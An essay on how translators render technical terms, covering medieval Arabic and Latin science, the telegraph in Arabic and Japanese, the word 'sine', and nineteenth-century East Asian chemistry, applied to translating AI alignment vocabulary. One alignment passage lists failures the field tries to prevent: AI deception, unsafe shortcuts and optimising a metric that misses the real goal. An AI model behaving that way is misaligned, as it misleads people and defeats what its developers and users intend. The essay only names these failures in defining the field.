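# How the translation of technical vocabulary shapes the spread of a field, from medieval science to AI alignment

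## What happens when a technical word enters another language?

Scientific ideas have often moved between languages, as when Greek medicine and astronomy were translated into Arabic, Arabic learning into Latin, and European chemistry and engineering into Chinese and Japanese. Each time, translators had to find words for things their own language had no name for. Translators now face the same task with AI alignment, a young field whose literature is mostly in English. Their choices might speed the spread of a science or mislead its readers. They might also matter very little compared with the supply of books, teachers and money.

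### Concepts and terms

A concept is an idea that a field uses, and a term is the word or phrase that names it in one language. *Terminology work and terminology science* (2019), a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge created by a unique combination of characteristics". The concept "chair", for instance, differs from "stool" by one characteristic, the support for the back. ISO adds that concepts need not belong to any particular language, but that social and cultural background often leads people to categorise things differently. Translation is therefore possible, but it takes more than looking words up.

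People can use ordinary words without first learning a definition. The linguist John Humbley, writing in *Terminology Science & Research* (2009), says that children pick up colour words as they learn their native language, whereas technical words such as those of differential calculus have to be taught along with the subject. A reader who meets a new term in translation therefore often has no experience to check it against.

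A new term also has to fit with related terms. The current edition of ISO's guide to making and managing terms, *Terminology work* (2022), treats concepts as parts of a system, each related to its neighbours. Whoever chooses a word for "telegraph" also has to think about "telegram", and before long about "telephone".

Humbley distinguishes between naming a concept as it first emerges and finding an equivalent for one that another language has already named and defined. Translators do the second, so they start with a defined concept, which helps them, and a foreign term whose form may or may not be worth imitating.

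### Five ways to render "telegraph"

Translators can borrow the foreign word by its sound, translate it part by part (a calque), give an everyday word a new technical sense (semantic extension), make up a new word (coinage), or leave the foreign word in the text. ISO's *Terminology work* (2009) offers some standards for judging the result. A term should be transparent, meaning that a reader can work out at least part of its meaning from its parts, as with "torque wrench" but not "monkey wrench". It should also be short and yield further words. ISO prefers "herb" to "medicinal plant", for example, because "herb" gives "herbal" and "herbalist". These standards conflict, because each characteristic added to a term makes it more precise but longer.

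"Telegraph" comes from Greek parts meaning "far" and "write". French and German speakers could recognise the word, but Arabic speakers could not, and one Arabic solution was to borrow the sound, as *tiligraaf*. Borrowing is quick, and the new word has no older local meaning to mislead anyone, but readers can't work out what it means from its form. The economists Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, remark that an Arabic speaker could no more guess the meaning of *tiligraaf* from its spelling than an English speaker could guess that of "algebra", which comes from Arabic *al-jabr*. English-speaking schoolchildren still learn algebra, so opaque terms need not stop people from learning a science. They do make it harder to learn, especially from a manual with dozens of such words on a page.

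Leaving "telegraph" in its foreign spelling keeps the link to the foreign literature exact, which suits specialists who read both languages. For everyone else it is worse than borrowing, because a reader who does not know the script cannot pronounce the word. Japanese writers of the 1870s often compromised by printing Chinese characters for the meaning and setting the sound *teregarafu* beside them in small phonetic letters, as Arai (新井) records in *近代黎明期の通信*, a history of the Japanese words for telegraph and telephone.

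A calque is only as transparent as the word it copies. A calque of "telegraph" would give something like "far-writer", which is a poor description, since a posted letter is also writing that goes far, and nothing in the phrase suggests electricity. The word "electricity" goes back to the Greek for amber, which attracts light objects when rubbed, and the Egyptian translator Rifāʿa al-Ṭahṭāwī built the Arabic *kahrabāʾ* on a word for amber too. Drozdík (2000), in *Innovative Elements in the 19th Century Arabic Lexicon*, classes *kahrabāʾ* as a calque and notes that Arabic still uses it. A beginner learns little about electric current from amber in either language.

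Arabic gained another word for the telegraph by semantic extension, which gives an existing word a new meaning. Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary, lists both "lightning" and "telegraph" as meanings of *barq*. The word is short and familiar, and other terms can be formed from its root. Arabic builds much of its vocabulary on roots of three consonants, and arabic.fi's *Arabic for telegram* gives *barqiyya*, from the same root as *barq*, as the word for a telegram. However, readers need context to tell whether *barq* means lightning or the telegraph. The everyday meaning also doesn't determine which technical meaning the word will acquire. Persian borrowed *barq* from Arabic, and Encyclopædia Iranica's *BARQ* (1988) gives it as the modern Persian term for electricity.

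The Japanese word for the telegraph, *denshin*, is a coinage that joins the characters for "electric" and "message". It describes the machine afresh and is not a calque, since neither character corresponds to "far" or "write", the Greek roots of "telegraph". Juhász and colleagues concede that a Japanese reader might not recognise a telegraph in "electric message" at first sight, but argue that the word is easy to remember once learnt, because literate Japanese knew the characters much as educated Europeans knew Greek and Latin roots. The argument is plausible, but it rests on how the words are built rather than on a test of what readers remembered.

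*Denshin* was plainly easy to build further words from. In newspapers and dictionaries, Arai found *denshinki* for the telegraph machine and *denshinkyoku* for the telegraph office, along with compounds for telegraph poles, stamps and codes. The "electric" character in *denshin* also appears in *denpō*, "telegram", and *denwa*, "telephone".

### How *denshin* got its meaning

Juhász and colleagues credit Fukuzawa Yukichi, a well-known government translator, with creating the word *denshin* from "electric" and "message" in 1866. Arai's evidence complicates this account. Writers at first spelled *denshin* with a different character, also pronounced *den*, that means "transmit". An English-Japanese dictionary of 1862 has the "transmit" spelling, and one of 1873 has "electric". Some government papers already used "electric" in 1868, while Fukuzawa was still using "transmit" in a book of 1869.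 The glossary of the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records (JACAR) shows the same change in official names. The telegraph offices of 1869 had "transmit" in their title, and the bureau that replaced them in August 1871 had "electric".

The two spellings sound alike, so listeners would not have noticed the change. In writing, the new spelling described the technology, whereas the old one could have described a postman.

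People also wrote the borrowed *teregarafu*, and some said *harigane-dayori*, "wire-message". By 1893, a Japanese dictionary listed *teregarafu* as an obsolete word that had been current for a short while after 1868. "Wire-message" would have become inaccurate once wireless telegraphy arrived. To avoid this kind of problem, ISO advises naming things by characteristics that technology will not soon change.

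The same change in spelling happened again with the telephone. It reached Japan in 1877, when the telegraph was already usually written with the character for "electric", but newspapers still wrote *denwa* with the character for "transmit". Arai's earliest newspaper example with "electric" dates from 1882, and the older spelling was still appearing in 1896. Keeping related terms consistent is sensible, but writers in a hurry did not do it automatically.

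The usual contrast between Japanese *denshin* and Arabic *tiligraaf* thus reflects two choices that the structure of the languages did not dictate. Japanese had a borrowed word available but dropped it, and Arabic had a native word as well as the borrowed one. A clever translator could not settle the matter alone. Creager and Schäfer (2019), in *History of Science in a World of Readers*, cite the historian Bettina Dietz's work on botanical Latin, in which translators' one-off solutions became standard terms because other people kept using them. Juhász and colleagues see this as a coordination problem. They argue that readers gain little from good words if every translator uses different ones, and that in Japan it took government-sponsored dictionaries to get translators to use the same terms.

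### Relay languages

A text or term sometimes reaches a new language through a third, called a relay language. Juhász and colleagues retell the story of Ishikawa Masatatsu, an adviser to the Japanese lord Shimazu Nariakira, who showed him a book in English. Ishikawa read Dutch but no English, so he sent the book to Nagasaki for translation into Dutch, and only then learnt that it was about cotton spinning. The resulting mill, the forerunner of Japan's modern spinning industry, opened in 1867, eleven years after Shimazu had hired him. The economists blame the long delay on this roundabout way of learning, but the Dutch translation took only one of the eleven years, so the delay must have had other causes too.

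Besides taking time, a relay can affect which feature of a thing gets into its name. The French term for a jet engine, *moteur à réaction*, refers to the reaction, and one early Arabic name, Drozdík reports, simply spelled out the French. In 1944 a Cairo magazine translated an article from English, where the term refers to the jet, and called the jet plane *ṭāʾira naffātha*, using an adjective from a verb that means "to spit" or "to expel". Readers took to this name almost at once.

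Relay translation also adds a second stage at which errors can enter. If the intermediate translator picks a word that is too broad, the next translator can't tell which distinction was lost unless someone checks the original text.

### Three outcomes, and what else might cause them

The choice of words could affect the spread of a field in three ways. One is adoption, meaning that people use the field's ideas or methods. Adoption is separate from the success of a term, since a country can build telegraph lines under a borrowed name, or have a native word for the telegraph in its dictionaries without having any telegraphs.

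Another outcome is that readers misunderstand a term, either attaching the wrong concept to it or blurring two concepts together. Ellious Bocthor, a Copt from Upper Egypt who compiled a French-Arabic dictionary published in 1828–1829, translated "electricity" with a word meaning "attraction", presumably because static electricity attracts scraps of paper. But many other things attract, including magnets, and Drozdík notes that Arabic physics ended up using the word for gravitation. Transparent terms carry this risk in particular, because readers can guess at their meaning instead of looking up a definition, as they would for an opaque word.

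The slowest outcome to appear is a local research tradition, in which people teach, publish and develop the field in their own language instead of only reading imported work. Vocabulary could plausibly help, since lecturers need words to teach with and researchers need existing words from which to build new terms. Researchers can also discuss their work in a mixture of languages in their own country and publish in a foreign one.

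It is hard to show that a word caused any of this, because other changes usually accompany new words. Drozdík describes an official Egyptian newspaper from 1828 and a state translation school from 1835, both under Muhammad Ali, who was set on building a modern state. Arabic became the sole official language in 1863, and English displaced it after the British occupation of 1882. The schools, the press and the government changed along with the vocabulary throughout. In Japan, likewise, the state that sponsored the dictionaries also paid for translations, expanded elementary and university education, and raised the taxes to fund it all.

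The arrival of a technology can also create the vocabulary for it. Japanese newspapers of the 1880s had words for telegraph poles and telegraph stamps because Japan by then had both. Comparing countries does not separate cause from effect, because linguistic distance goes along with differences in institutions, religion and trade routes. Juhász and colleagues find that in 1870 and 1913, places whose main language was more distant from English tended to be poorer, even after allowing for physical distance, but they decline to interpret the pattern as causal.

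The ideal comparison would keep the books and teachers the same and vary only the words. The closest real cases are rival terms used in the same language at the same time, such as the two Arabic words for electricity. That example mostly shows what happened to the words themselves, because Arabic readers learnt about electricity either way.

### AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend or, on some accounts, what is good. People in the field disagree about how much it covers. *What is AI Alignment?*, a short definition from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes the aim as matching a system's goals and behaviour to what people actually want, including in new situations where following instructions literally would do harm. It lists failures to prevent, including deception, unsafe shortcuts, and optimising a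 metric that misses the real objective.

Nearly all of this vocabulary is everyday English. "Telegraph" looked technical, but "alignment", "safety", "deception" and "reward" do not, because English-speaking researchers created these terms by semantic extension, giving existing words new senses. ISO warns that this can cause confusion and ambiguity, and translation makes the problem worse. Another language may use one word for lining up the wheels of a car and another for bringing two people's aims into agreement, so the translator has to decide which meaning "alignment" was meant to evoke. Borrowing the sound of the English word avoids that decision but loses the associations of the everyday word. Coining a descriptive term commits the translator to one reading of a concept whose scope is disputed and whose English sense has shifted. If the translator uses an everyday equivalent, readers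 may not realise that it is a technical term and so will have no reason to look for its definition.

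## How did medieval translators build scientific vocabularies in Arabic and Latin?

Translators in eighth-century Baghdad had to find Arabic words for medicine, mathematics, astronomy and philosophy all at once, whereas translators of AI alignment have one small field to cover. Over roughly two centuries, they and their successors translated into Arabic most of the Greek works that scholars in late antique Alexandria had read. Pormann's *Translation Movement* divides this work into an early period in the late eighth century, when Arabic had no established technical vocabulary; a heyday in the mid-ninth; and a last phase in the early tenth. From the late eleventh century, other translators put many of the same books into Latin, along with the Arabic works that built on them.

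### Syriac before Arabic

Many of the Baghdad translators were Christians who spoke Syriac, a form of Aramaic related to Arabic. Syriac scholars had been translating Greek science for about three centuries, so they had already dealt with Greek terms that had no equivalent in their language. Sergius of Reshʿayna, a physician trained in Alexandria who died in 536, spelled many Greek words in Syriac letters instead of translating them. Modern historians often took this as a sign of clumsy, word-by-word translation. Bhayro (2017) objects in *Galen in Syriac* that hardly any of these historians had read the manuscripts, most of which remain unpublished.

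Bhayro's explanation is that Sergius's readers admired Greek and wanted to follow the Greek text, so Greek plant names were useful to them. By the ninth century Greek had lost its prestige and Syriac had gained many newly formed words, so the borrowings no longer helped readers. Sergius also did not borrow mechanically. In a passage on asparagus by Galen, the second-century Greek physician whose books dominated medieval medicine, the word *genos*, "kind", appears twice. Sergius borrowed it the first time and wrote "all those that are like these" the second.

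Historians disagree about how often Greek works were translated into Arabic through Syriac. *The paradigmatic translator and his method* (2015), a study of the most famous Baghdad translator, Hunayn ibn Ishaq, concludes that he typically translated into Syriac first and then from Syriac into Arabic. Bhayro replies that Hunayn reports doing so for only a small minority of books. On this view, Hunayn made most of his Syriac versions for Christian physicians. One of these physicians had Hunayn's nephew Hubaysh translate a work from Hunayn's Arabic into Syriac. Hunayn may have made Syriac drafts that he didn't mention, so the question remains open. In any case, working through Syriac was less risky in Hunayn's workshop because he read all three languages and collected the Greek manuscripts himself.

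### How Hunayn worked

Hunayn, who died in 873, was a physician at the caliph's court. In 855 or 856 he wrote a long letter, known as the *Epistle*, to a courtier who sponsored him, listing the translations of Galen that he knew or had made. *A New “Edition” of Ḥunayn's Risāla* (Gutas, 2018) counts it among the most important medieval documents in the history of medicine. For many of the books, Hunayn recorded who had commissioned the translation and his own age at the time. He thought readers needed to know both because, he wrote, a translation depends on the translator's competence and "the person it was made for" (quoted in Vagelpohl, 2018, *The user-friendly Galen*).

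Hunayn first translated Galen's book on the medical sects into Syriac in his early twenties, from a single damaged Greek manuscript. In his forties, after gathering several more, he compared the copies to establish a sound Greek text and corrected his Syriac translation against it. A few years later he translated the corrected Syriac into Arabic for another patron.

Comparing manuscripts could matter more than choosing words. When Hunayn translated Galen's work on simple drugs, he found that many Greek manuscripts had "chasteberry seed" where it made no medical sense, because Galen later says that chasteberry leaves suppress sexual activity. Hunayn concluded that a copyist had confused two similar Greek words, *lygos* (chasteberry) and *linon* (flax). Vagelpohl reproduces the note Hunayn put in the translation. A translator who knew the right Arabic word for chasteberry but lacked Hunayn's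 knowledge of Galen would have passed on the wrong drug.

Patrons influenced the wording too. Hunayn redid a Syriac translation in a simpler, looser style at the request of a physician named Bukhtishuʿ. The sponsors of the Arabic versions were mostly laymen and scholars with a general interest in medicine, and Vagelpohl thinks they needed more explanation than practising doctors did.

In the *Epistle*, Hunayn called one of Sergius's translations poor. Bhayro suspects a financial motive, because Hunayn was selling replacements, though Gutas has argued that the criticism was not self-promotion. According to a comparison by Pormann that Bhayro cites, Hunayn relied on Sergius's versions much more than he admitted. Barry (2018), in *Was Hunayn Ibn Ishāq the Author of the Arabic Translation*, shows that the Arabic version of a medical handbook by Paul of Aegina, traditionally attributed to Hunayn,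 dates from well before his career. The Arabic medical vocabulary therefore had more contributors, and earlier ones, than Hunayn's reputation suggests.

### From Greek words to Arabic ones

The early translators often spelled out a Greek word in Arabic letters because they had no Arabic equivalent to hand. 1001 Inventions' *Life is short, the Art is long* illustrates the difference between transliterating and translating with aloe, which could appear as *ʾalūʾī*, the Greek word in Arabic letters, or as *ṣabir*, an Arabic name for it. Replacing the Greek word was easy in this case because Arabic speakers already had the plant and a name for it.

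"Epidemic" was harder to translate. The Greek word is the title of a set of books attributed to Hippocrates, and Hunayn borrowed it as *Ibīdhīmīyā* in the titles of his own digests. In the text of Galen's commentary on these books, he replaced the term with a definition. Where Galen wrote "epidemic diseases", Hunayn wrote of one disease that affects a large group of people, at the same time and in the same area, contrary to what the inhabitants are used to. He repeated this several times, and Vagelpohl suggests he may have wanted to drill the definition into his readers. The definition was clear but too long to serve as a term. A later digest has a short Arabic name in its title, *al-amrāḍ al-wāfida*, "visiting diseases". The manuscript credits Hunayn, but its vocabulary differs from his, and Vagelpohl thinks it may be the work of Ibn al-Tayyib, a physician who died in 1043. "Visiting" doesn't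 convey that many people in one place fall ill with the same disease, so the short term worked best for readers who had already learnt the long definition.

Hunayn explained pneumonia and pleurisy in Arabic and then added their Greek names in Arabic letters, according to *The Graeco-Arab translation movement* (2021), a student-journal article that draws on the historian Glen Cooper. A reader could learn what each disease was and still recognise its name in another book. Hunayn also often translated one Greek word with two Arabic words. *Kalos* can mean both "good" and "beautiful", so he wrote *ḥasan jamīl*, "good and beautiful". The commentary on the *Epidemics* contains hundreds of such pairs, though Vagelpohl finds that most of them translate ordinary words and are a habit of style.

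Drug names took longest to translate. Istifan ibn Basil translated Dioscorides' Greek book on medicinal substances into Arabic in Baghdad in the mid-ninth century, and Hunayn corrected the result. Istifan left a drug's name in Greek whenever he couldn't find an Arabic equivalent, hoping that someone after him would know one. In the tenth century the Byzantine emperor sent a copy of the Greek text to the ruler of Muslim Spain, warning that it would be useless without someone who knew Greek and could recognise the drugs. The emperor then sent a monk, Niqula, who worked through the names with a local physician, Hasday ibn Shaprut. When Niqula died, only a few drugs remained unidentified.

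*Toward a New Definition of Translation*, the introduction to a study of medieval Arabic translation, uses this story to argue that translators produced knowledge as well as passing it on. This is clearly true of drug names, because finding the Arabic word required identifying the plant Dioscorides meant. Ibn Juljul, a physician who had learnt from both men, later wrote one book explaining the drug names in Dioscorides and another on drugs that Dioscorides had left out.

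Ibn Juljul called the subject of these books *hayūlā al-ṭibb*, "the matter of medicine", using the Arabic spelling of *hylē*, the Greek philosophers' word for matter. Arabic words thus tended to replace Greek ones, though not always, and a borrowed term could stay in use even after Arabic had an equivalent.

### Arabic into Latin

Constantine the African, a monk in southern Italy who died before 1099, was the first important translator of Arabic medicine into Latin. He translated a popular handbook by the Tunisian physician Ibn al-Jazzar, adapting his sources freely, and he translated the Hippocratic *Aphorisms* from Arabic. Hunayn's own introduction to Galen's medicine was also available in Latin by the end of the eleventh century, under the title *Isagoge*, and remained a standard text for over two hundred years.

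Europe still had no agreed vocabulary. Topoi, a Berlin research group on the ancient world, compared Hunayn's Arabic *Aphorisms* with Constantine's Latin and several Hebrew versions, and found that technical terms varied widely between translators. One Hebrew term for dropsy, a swelling caused by fluid, was "bad water".

Gerard of Cremona (1114–1187) worked in Toledo, which Christian forces had taken in 1085 and where Arabic books were plentiful. His pupils credited him with about seventy translations, and the historian Charles Burnett has argued that Gerard and his colleagues chose texts systematically, following a list of the sciences by the philosopher al-Farabi. Gerard translated much more literally than Constantine and kept the Arabic word where he had no Latin one. His version of the *Canon of Medicine* by Avicenna, the Persian physician and philosopher, calls the lining of the abdomen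 *siphac* and the wall of the abdomen *mirach*, both Arabic words whose parts would have meant nothing to a Latin reader.

Literal translation worked well when the Arabic term was itself a description. Greek anatomists had compared one layer of the eye to a net and another to horn, and Arabic physicians called them *shabakiyya*, "net-like", and *qarniyya*, "horn-like". Greek Reporter (2026) describes a recent study of Hunayn's eye terms, which concludes that he adapted the Greek concepts without losing precision. Latin translators then made *retina* from the word for a net and *cornea* from the word for horn. Most people who say "retina" today don't think of a net, but this causes them no problems.

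### The sine, step by step

The word "sine" went through the same chain of languages with much less luck. Greek astronomers worked with chords, a chord being the straight line that joins the two ends of an arc. Indian astronomers found it more convenient to take half the chord of twice the angle, because this line is one side of a right-angled triangle whose longest side is the radius. In modern notation, for a circle of radius *R*,

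½ chord(2θ) = *R* sin θ.

In a circle of radius 60, the chord of 60° is also 60, because the chord and two radii form an equilateral triangle. Half the chord, 30, corresponds to an angle of 30°. Dividing it by the radius gives the modern value, sin 30° = ½.

The Indian astronomer Aryabhata, writing in 499, called this line *ardha-jyā*, "half-chord", and then shortened it to *jyā*, "chord". The name was therefore already inaccurate when Arabic translators copied the sound of a variant, *jīvā*. Arabic has no *v*, so the word became *jīb* or *jība*, which had no other meaning in Arabic.

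The trouble came from the spelling. Arabic omits short vowels but writes the long *ī*, using the same letter as for the sound *ay*, so *jīb* and *jayb* are both written *j-y-b*. The textbook writer Howard Eves, quoted by the mathematics blog pballew (2022), says less exactly that Arabic omits vowels and so wrote the word as *jb*. *Jayb* is an ordinary Arabic word for the fold of a garment at the breast, or a pocket, and readers who had never heard the Sanskrit word naturally saw the one they knew.

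MacTutor's *The trigonometric functions* places the change to *jayb* in later Arabic writings, and Paris Observatory's *An Etymological Dictionary of Astronomy and Astrophysics* also has *jayb* in Arabic before any Latin version. If they are right, the translator who wrote *sinus*, Latin for a fold or a bosom, was faithfully translating the word that Arabic astronomers used. It is still common to blame a Latin translator for the change, as the astronomy blog telescoper does when it calls *sinus* a mistranslation. Historians have credited both Plato of Tivoli and Gerard of Cremona with being the first to translate *jayb* as *sinus*.

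There is no sign that the mistake damaged anyone's trigonometry. By 980 the Baghdad mathematician Abu'l-Wafa knew that sin 2θ = 2 sin θ cos θ, although his word for sine meant either nothing or "pocket". Readers learnt what a sine was from a diagram and a table of numbers, and could check their understanding by calculating. The tables were also reused apart from the prose around them. *Toward a New Definition of Translation* quotes the historian Scott Montgomery, who describes Persian compilers of astronomical handbooks taking tables, phrases and calculations from different works, recombining them and updating the old figures.

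The name *sinus* was also too odd to mislead. A student who reads that the "fold" of 30° is half the radius will not take the word literally, whereas Bocthor's "attraction" was a plausible enough name for electricity to give readers the wrong idea. According to telescoper, the sine spread slowly in Europe. This seems more likely to be because European astronomers had learnt their trade from Ptolemy's *Almagest*, which uses chords, than because the word was opaque. Copernicus used the sine but called it "half of the chord of the double angle". His phrase describes the line exactly, but *sinus* became the standard name.

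### The humanists and the "barbaric" terms

By about 1500, humanist scholars, who admired classical Latin and Greek, found Gerard's Latin embarrassing. Hasse (2022), in *Renaissance Scholars on Why They Translate Scientific and Philosophical Works from Arabic*, collects the prefaces in which they and their opponents explained their views. The Swiss physician Alban Thorer, who published a medical work by the Persian physician Rhazes in 1544, thought Arab writers seemed confused mainly because of their translators' unkempt style and "false and obscure Arabic and barbaric terms". The Valencian professor Miguel Ledesma wrote in 1547 of "millions of mistakes" affecting Avicenna.

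Some of the complaints were justified. Girolamo Ramusio, physician to the Venetian embassy in Damascus in the 1480s, compared the *Canon* in Arabic with Gerard's Latin and found omissions, distortions and contradictions. Yet Hasse shows that Thorer and Ledesma rewrote Gerard's Latin in a better style instead of making new translations. Ledesma owned an old manuscript and consulted someone who knew Arabic, but he also checked every passage against Galen and rejected what disagreed, without marking what he had cut or changed. He could therefore treat Avicenna's deliberate departures from Galen as errors.

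Andrea Alpago, Ramusio's successor in Damascus, spent about thirty years there reading Avicenna with an Arab physician, Ibn al-Makki. He corrected Gerard's translation of the *Canon* against the Arabic and compiled a lexicon explaining its Arabic names, especially those of drugs. An explained Arabic name was more useful to a pharmacist than an elegant Latin name for the wrong plant. The medical faculty at Padua endorsed the corrections in 1521, Alpago's nephew printed them in 1527, and from 1544 printers often included them in editions of the *Canon*.

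Elegant style could also help an author gain readers. Jacob Mantino, who translated the philosopher Averroes from Hebrew into moderately classical Latin, believed that many people condemned Averroes's teaching because the older translations were ugly. By contrast, Abraham de Balmes, who also translated from Hebrew, said he would rather face criticism for his rhetoric than change the author's meaning.

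The effort to remove Arabic terms succeeded only in part. Anatomists gave up *siphac* and *mirach*, but mathematicians kept "algebra" and astronomers kept "zenith" and "nadir". *Sinus* also survived, perhaps because it was already a good Latin word and did not look Arabic.

### Did a settled vocabulary make original research possible?

Several historians think the new words contributed greatly to later scholarship. Kessel holds that the medical lexicon Sergius created made further scholarship in Syriac possible. *Toward a New Definition of Translation* argues that new Arabic terms introduced by Thabit ibn Qurra, a ninth-century mathematician and translator, made science easier to understand and eventually helped produce original Arabic science.

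The dates don't fit a simple version of this claim, because original work began while the vocabulary was still unsettled. The same study dates the standardisation of terminology to around the beginning of the tenth century. By then al-Khwarizmi had written his algebra, al-Kindi works of philosophy, and Hunayn medical textbooks of his own. Even before 750, Masarjawayh, a physician in Basra, had added two chapters to a handbook he was translating and written treatises on foods and medicinal plants. Often the same people were producing both the vocabulary and the original work.

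Syriac allows a rough comparison with Arabic. In the ninth century it had the older scientific vocabulary, and Hunayn's workshop translated many of the same medical books into both languages. Bhayro insists that Syriac remained a living language of science into the thirteenth century, which suggests that a good vocabulary helps a tradition last. But physicians from Spain to India came to write in Arabic, and its advantage seems to have come more from its readership, court and state than from its terms. Kessel attributes Hunayn's extraordinary output to growing interest in medicine at the caliphs' courts, not to developments within Syriac medicine.

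Bhayro (2017), in *On the Problem of Syriac “Influence” in the Transmission of Greek Science*, finds that Syriac mattered a good deal in bringing Greek philosophy and medicine into Arabic but hardly at all in bringing astronomy. Arabic astronomy flourished anyway, so a science evidently did not need to inherit a stock of words for Greek ideas, at least if it could rely on numbers and diagrams.

The main rival explanation is that patrons wanted translations and paid for them. In *Greek Thought, Arabic Culture* (1998), Gutas traces the movement to the needs of Abbasid society, which wanted astrology to legitimise the dynasty, practical sciences for a growing city, and Aristotle's *Topics* to train Muslims for debates with Christians and Jews. *Early Arabic Translators, Their Methods and Problems* reports that one group of translators, which included Hunayn and Thabit, cost 500 gold dinars a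 month. Baghdad was also making paper by about the end of the eighth century. Paper was cheaper than parchment and made all books easier to copy, but that doesn't explain why people wanted these ones.

Money is not a complete explanation either. Bhayro points to signs that Sergius was well paid in the sixth century, yet no movement on the scale of Baghdad's followed. He also notes that Sergius professed a love of learning. Pormann (2024), in *Translation into Syriac, Arabic, and Hebrew*, now prefers to study several separate bursts of translation, each with its own context, instead of a single "movement". If he is right, there may be no single cause.

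Vocabulary and demand also reinforced each other. *Toward a New Definition of Translation* argues that a new term entered general use only where enough people were doing science to need it, and otherwise stayed with a small elite or disappeared. Once a term had caught on, later authors no longer had to explain it. At least fifteen Arabic medical writers used Hunayn's translation of the *Epidemics* commentary within four centuries. They could build on his definitions instead of inventing their own, but they were people who already had the books and a reason to read them.

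Latin Europe lacked even that much order for a long time. Gerard's *Canon*, with its *siphac* and its obscure passages, became prescribed reading at many universities, where lecturers and commentators explained what the translation left unclear. Alpago's corrections appeared in print 340 years after Gerard's death.

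## Why did China and Japan choose different words for the same sciences, and which words survived?

Nineteenth-century China and Japan allow a closer comparison than Baghdad and Toledo, because educated people in both countries wrote with Chinese characters and were translating much the same European science. People in one country could read a term made in the other, even though they pronounced it differently. The characters for "chemistry" are read *huaxue* in Chinese and *kagaku* in Japanese. Japanese scholars mostly joined existing characters into compounds, while many translators in China favored creating new characters. After 1895, Chinese writers adopted many Japanese compounds but kept their own names for the chemical elements.

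### Compounds from Dutch

For most of the period from 1603 to 1868, the Netherlands was the only Western country that traded with Japan, and Japanese scholars studied European science in Dutch books. The pioneers of this "Dutch learning" were mainly physicians, according to Kikuchi and Siderer (2021). In 1774, two of them, Maeno Ryōtaku and Sugita Genpaku, published a Japanese translation of a Dutch anatomy book that had itself been translated from German.

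*Translating Western Concepts by Creating New Characters* (Shen 2011) traces the translation of one word from that book, the Dutch *klier*, "gland". Sugita found no equivalent, so he spelled out its sound as *kiriru*. Ōtsuki Gentaku, who revised the book, tried "filtering sac" but feared it was not exact. In 1805 Udagawa Genshin created a new character, 腺, pronounced *sen*. Its left side means "flesh", and its right side is the character for a spring of water, which supplies both the sound and a comparison of the gland to a fountain.

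Such inventions were rare in Japan. The scholars of Dutch learning had a thorough Chinese education, and Shen reports that they thought only uneducated peasants made up characters. They could also read their sources, and Dutch was unusually easy to translate from. The Dutch *waterstof* plainly means "water substance", whereas an English reader needs some Greek to work out the parts of "hydrogen".

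Genshin's adopted son, Udagawa Yōan (1798–1846), used this to create much of the Japanese vocabulary of chemistry. His *Seimi kaisō* ("Introduction to Chemistry") came out in 21 volumes between 1837 and 1847 and drew on more than 24 European books. He translated the Dutch ending *-stof* as *so* ("element" or "essence") and then translated the rest of the word. *Waterstof* (hydrogen) became *suiso*, "water element", and *koolstof* (carbon) became *tanso*, "coal element". Most metals had Dutch names that could not be translated this way, so he spelled out their sounds. Kikuchi and Siderer add that he tried to avoid characters used in Confucian theories of nature, so that readers would not confuse the new chemistry with the old philosophy.

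Yōan's name for chemistry itself, *seimi*, which imitated the Dutch *chemie*, did not last. In the 1850s a Chinese term appeared, *huaxue*, "the study of change". Kawamoto Kōmin gave it a Japanese pronunciation, *kagaku*, and used it in the title of an 1861 textbook. He worked at the government's institute for Western books, which opened a Department of Refining in 1860 and renamed it the Department of Chemistry (*kagaku*) in 1865. Former professors and students of the institute dominated Japanese education after 1868, and Kikuchi and Siderer credit them with spreading the word. *Kagaku* was also easier to understand than *seimi*.

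### The acid in oxygen

The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier named oxygen from Greek words for "acid" and "produce" because he mistakenly believed that every acid contained it. Hydrochloric acid has no oxygen, and the element that the common acids share is hydrogen. The Dutch word *zuurstof*, "acid substance", preserved the mistake, and Yōan's calque *sanso*, "acid element", carried it into Japanese. Yōan's book also repeated other errors of the time. Five of the 58 elements it listed were mistaken, including light and caloric, the supposed substance of heat.

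In 1849 Benjamin Hobson, a British medical missionary in China, avoided the acid theory by calling oxygen *yangqi*, "nourishing gas", because it sustains life. The name is accurate, but it doesn't indicate how oxygen combines with other substances. *Qi* is also the traditional Chinese word for the stuff that makes up the world, an association of the kind Yōan had tried to avoid.

Japanese chemists learnt the modern theory of acids despite the misleading name *sanso* ("essence of acid"), as English speakers did despite "oxygen". The mistake is easier to see in Japanese than in the Greek roots of the English word. Some hospitals in Taiwan still used the Japanese name, and one teacher there liked to tell students about lying under an oxygen mask and noticing it on the gas cylinder.

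### One character for each element

John Fryer (1839–1928), an Englishman, joined the translation department of the Jiangnan Arsenal, a government factory in Shanghai, in 1868. Translators there usually worked in pairs. The foreigner explained the text aloud in Chinese, and a Chinese scholar who did not know the foreign language wrote it down. Shen (2025) points out in *The Frame of Western Learning* that this made calques (literal translations of a word's parts) almost impossible, because the scholar choosing the characters could not take the foreign word apart.

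Fryer and his Chinese colleague Xu Shou needed names for the 64 elements then known. They explained their method in an 1871 chemistry textbook. They kept old names, such as those for gold and iron, and recent ones they considered good, such as Hobson's for oxygen. For nearly all the rest, they took the first syllable of the Western name, or the second if the first was unsuitable, and found a character with a similar sound. They then added a radical, the part of a character that indicates a class of meaning.

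Uranium shows how much space this saved. Another translation from the Arsenal, a book on mineralogy, had spelled out the name in four characters, *you-ri-ni-en*. Fryer and Xu kept only the first, 由 (*you*), and put the metal radical, 金, beside it. The result, 鈾, is still the Chinese name for uranium. A reader can see that it is a metal and can usually guess how to pronounce it.

Some of their characters were old ones that had fallen out of use. The one for potassium had once meant "armour", and the philologist Zhang Taiyan complained that the one for antimony properly meant a kind of fiery bead. Fryer joked that if translators revived an ancient character for "coffee", some future patriot would write an essay proving that China had introduced coffee to the West.

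Fryer and Xu wanted a single character for each element so that they could name a compound by stringing its elements together, much as a formula does. Elman (2004), in *Traduttore, traditore*, reports the historian Wang Yangzong's finding that their names for compounds proved unproductive. The short element names survived even though one of the main reasons for them was gone. The radicals could also be misleading. Chemists of the time thought ammonium was a metal, and its Chinese character still has the metal radical.

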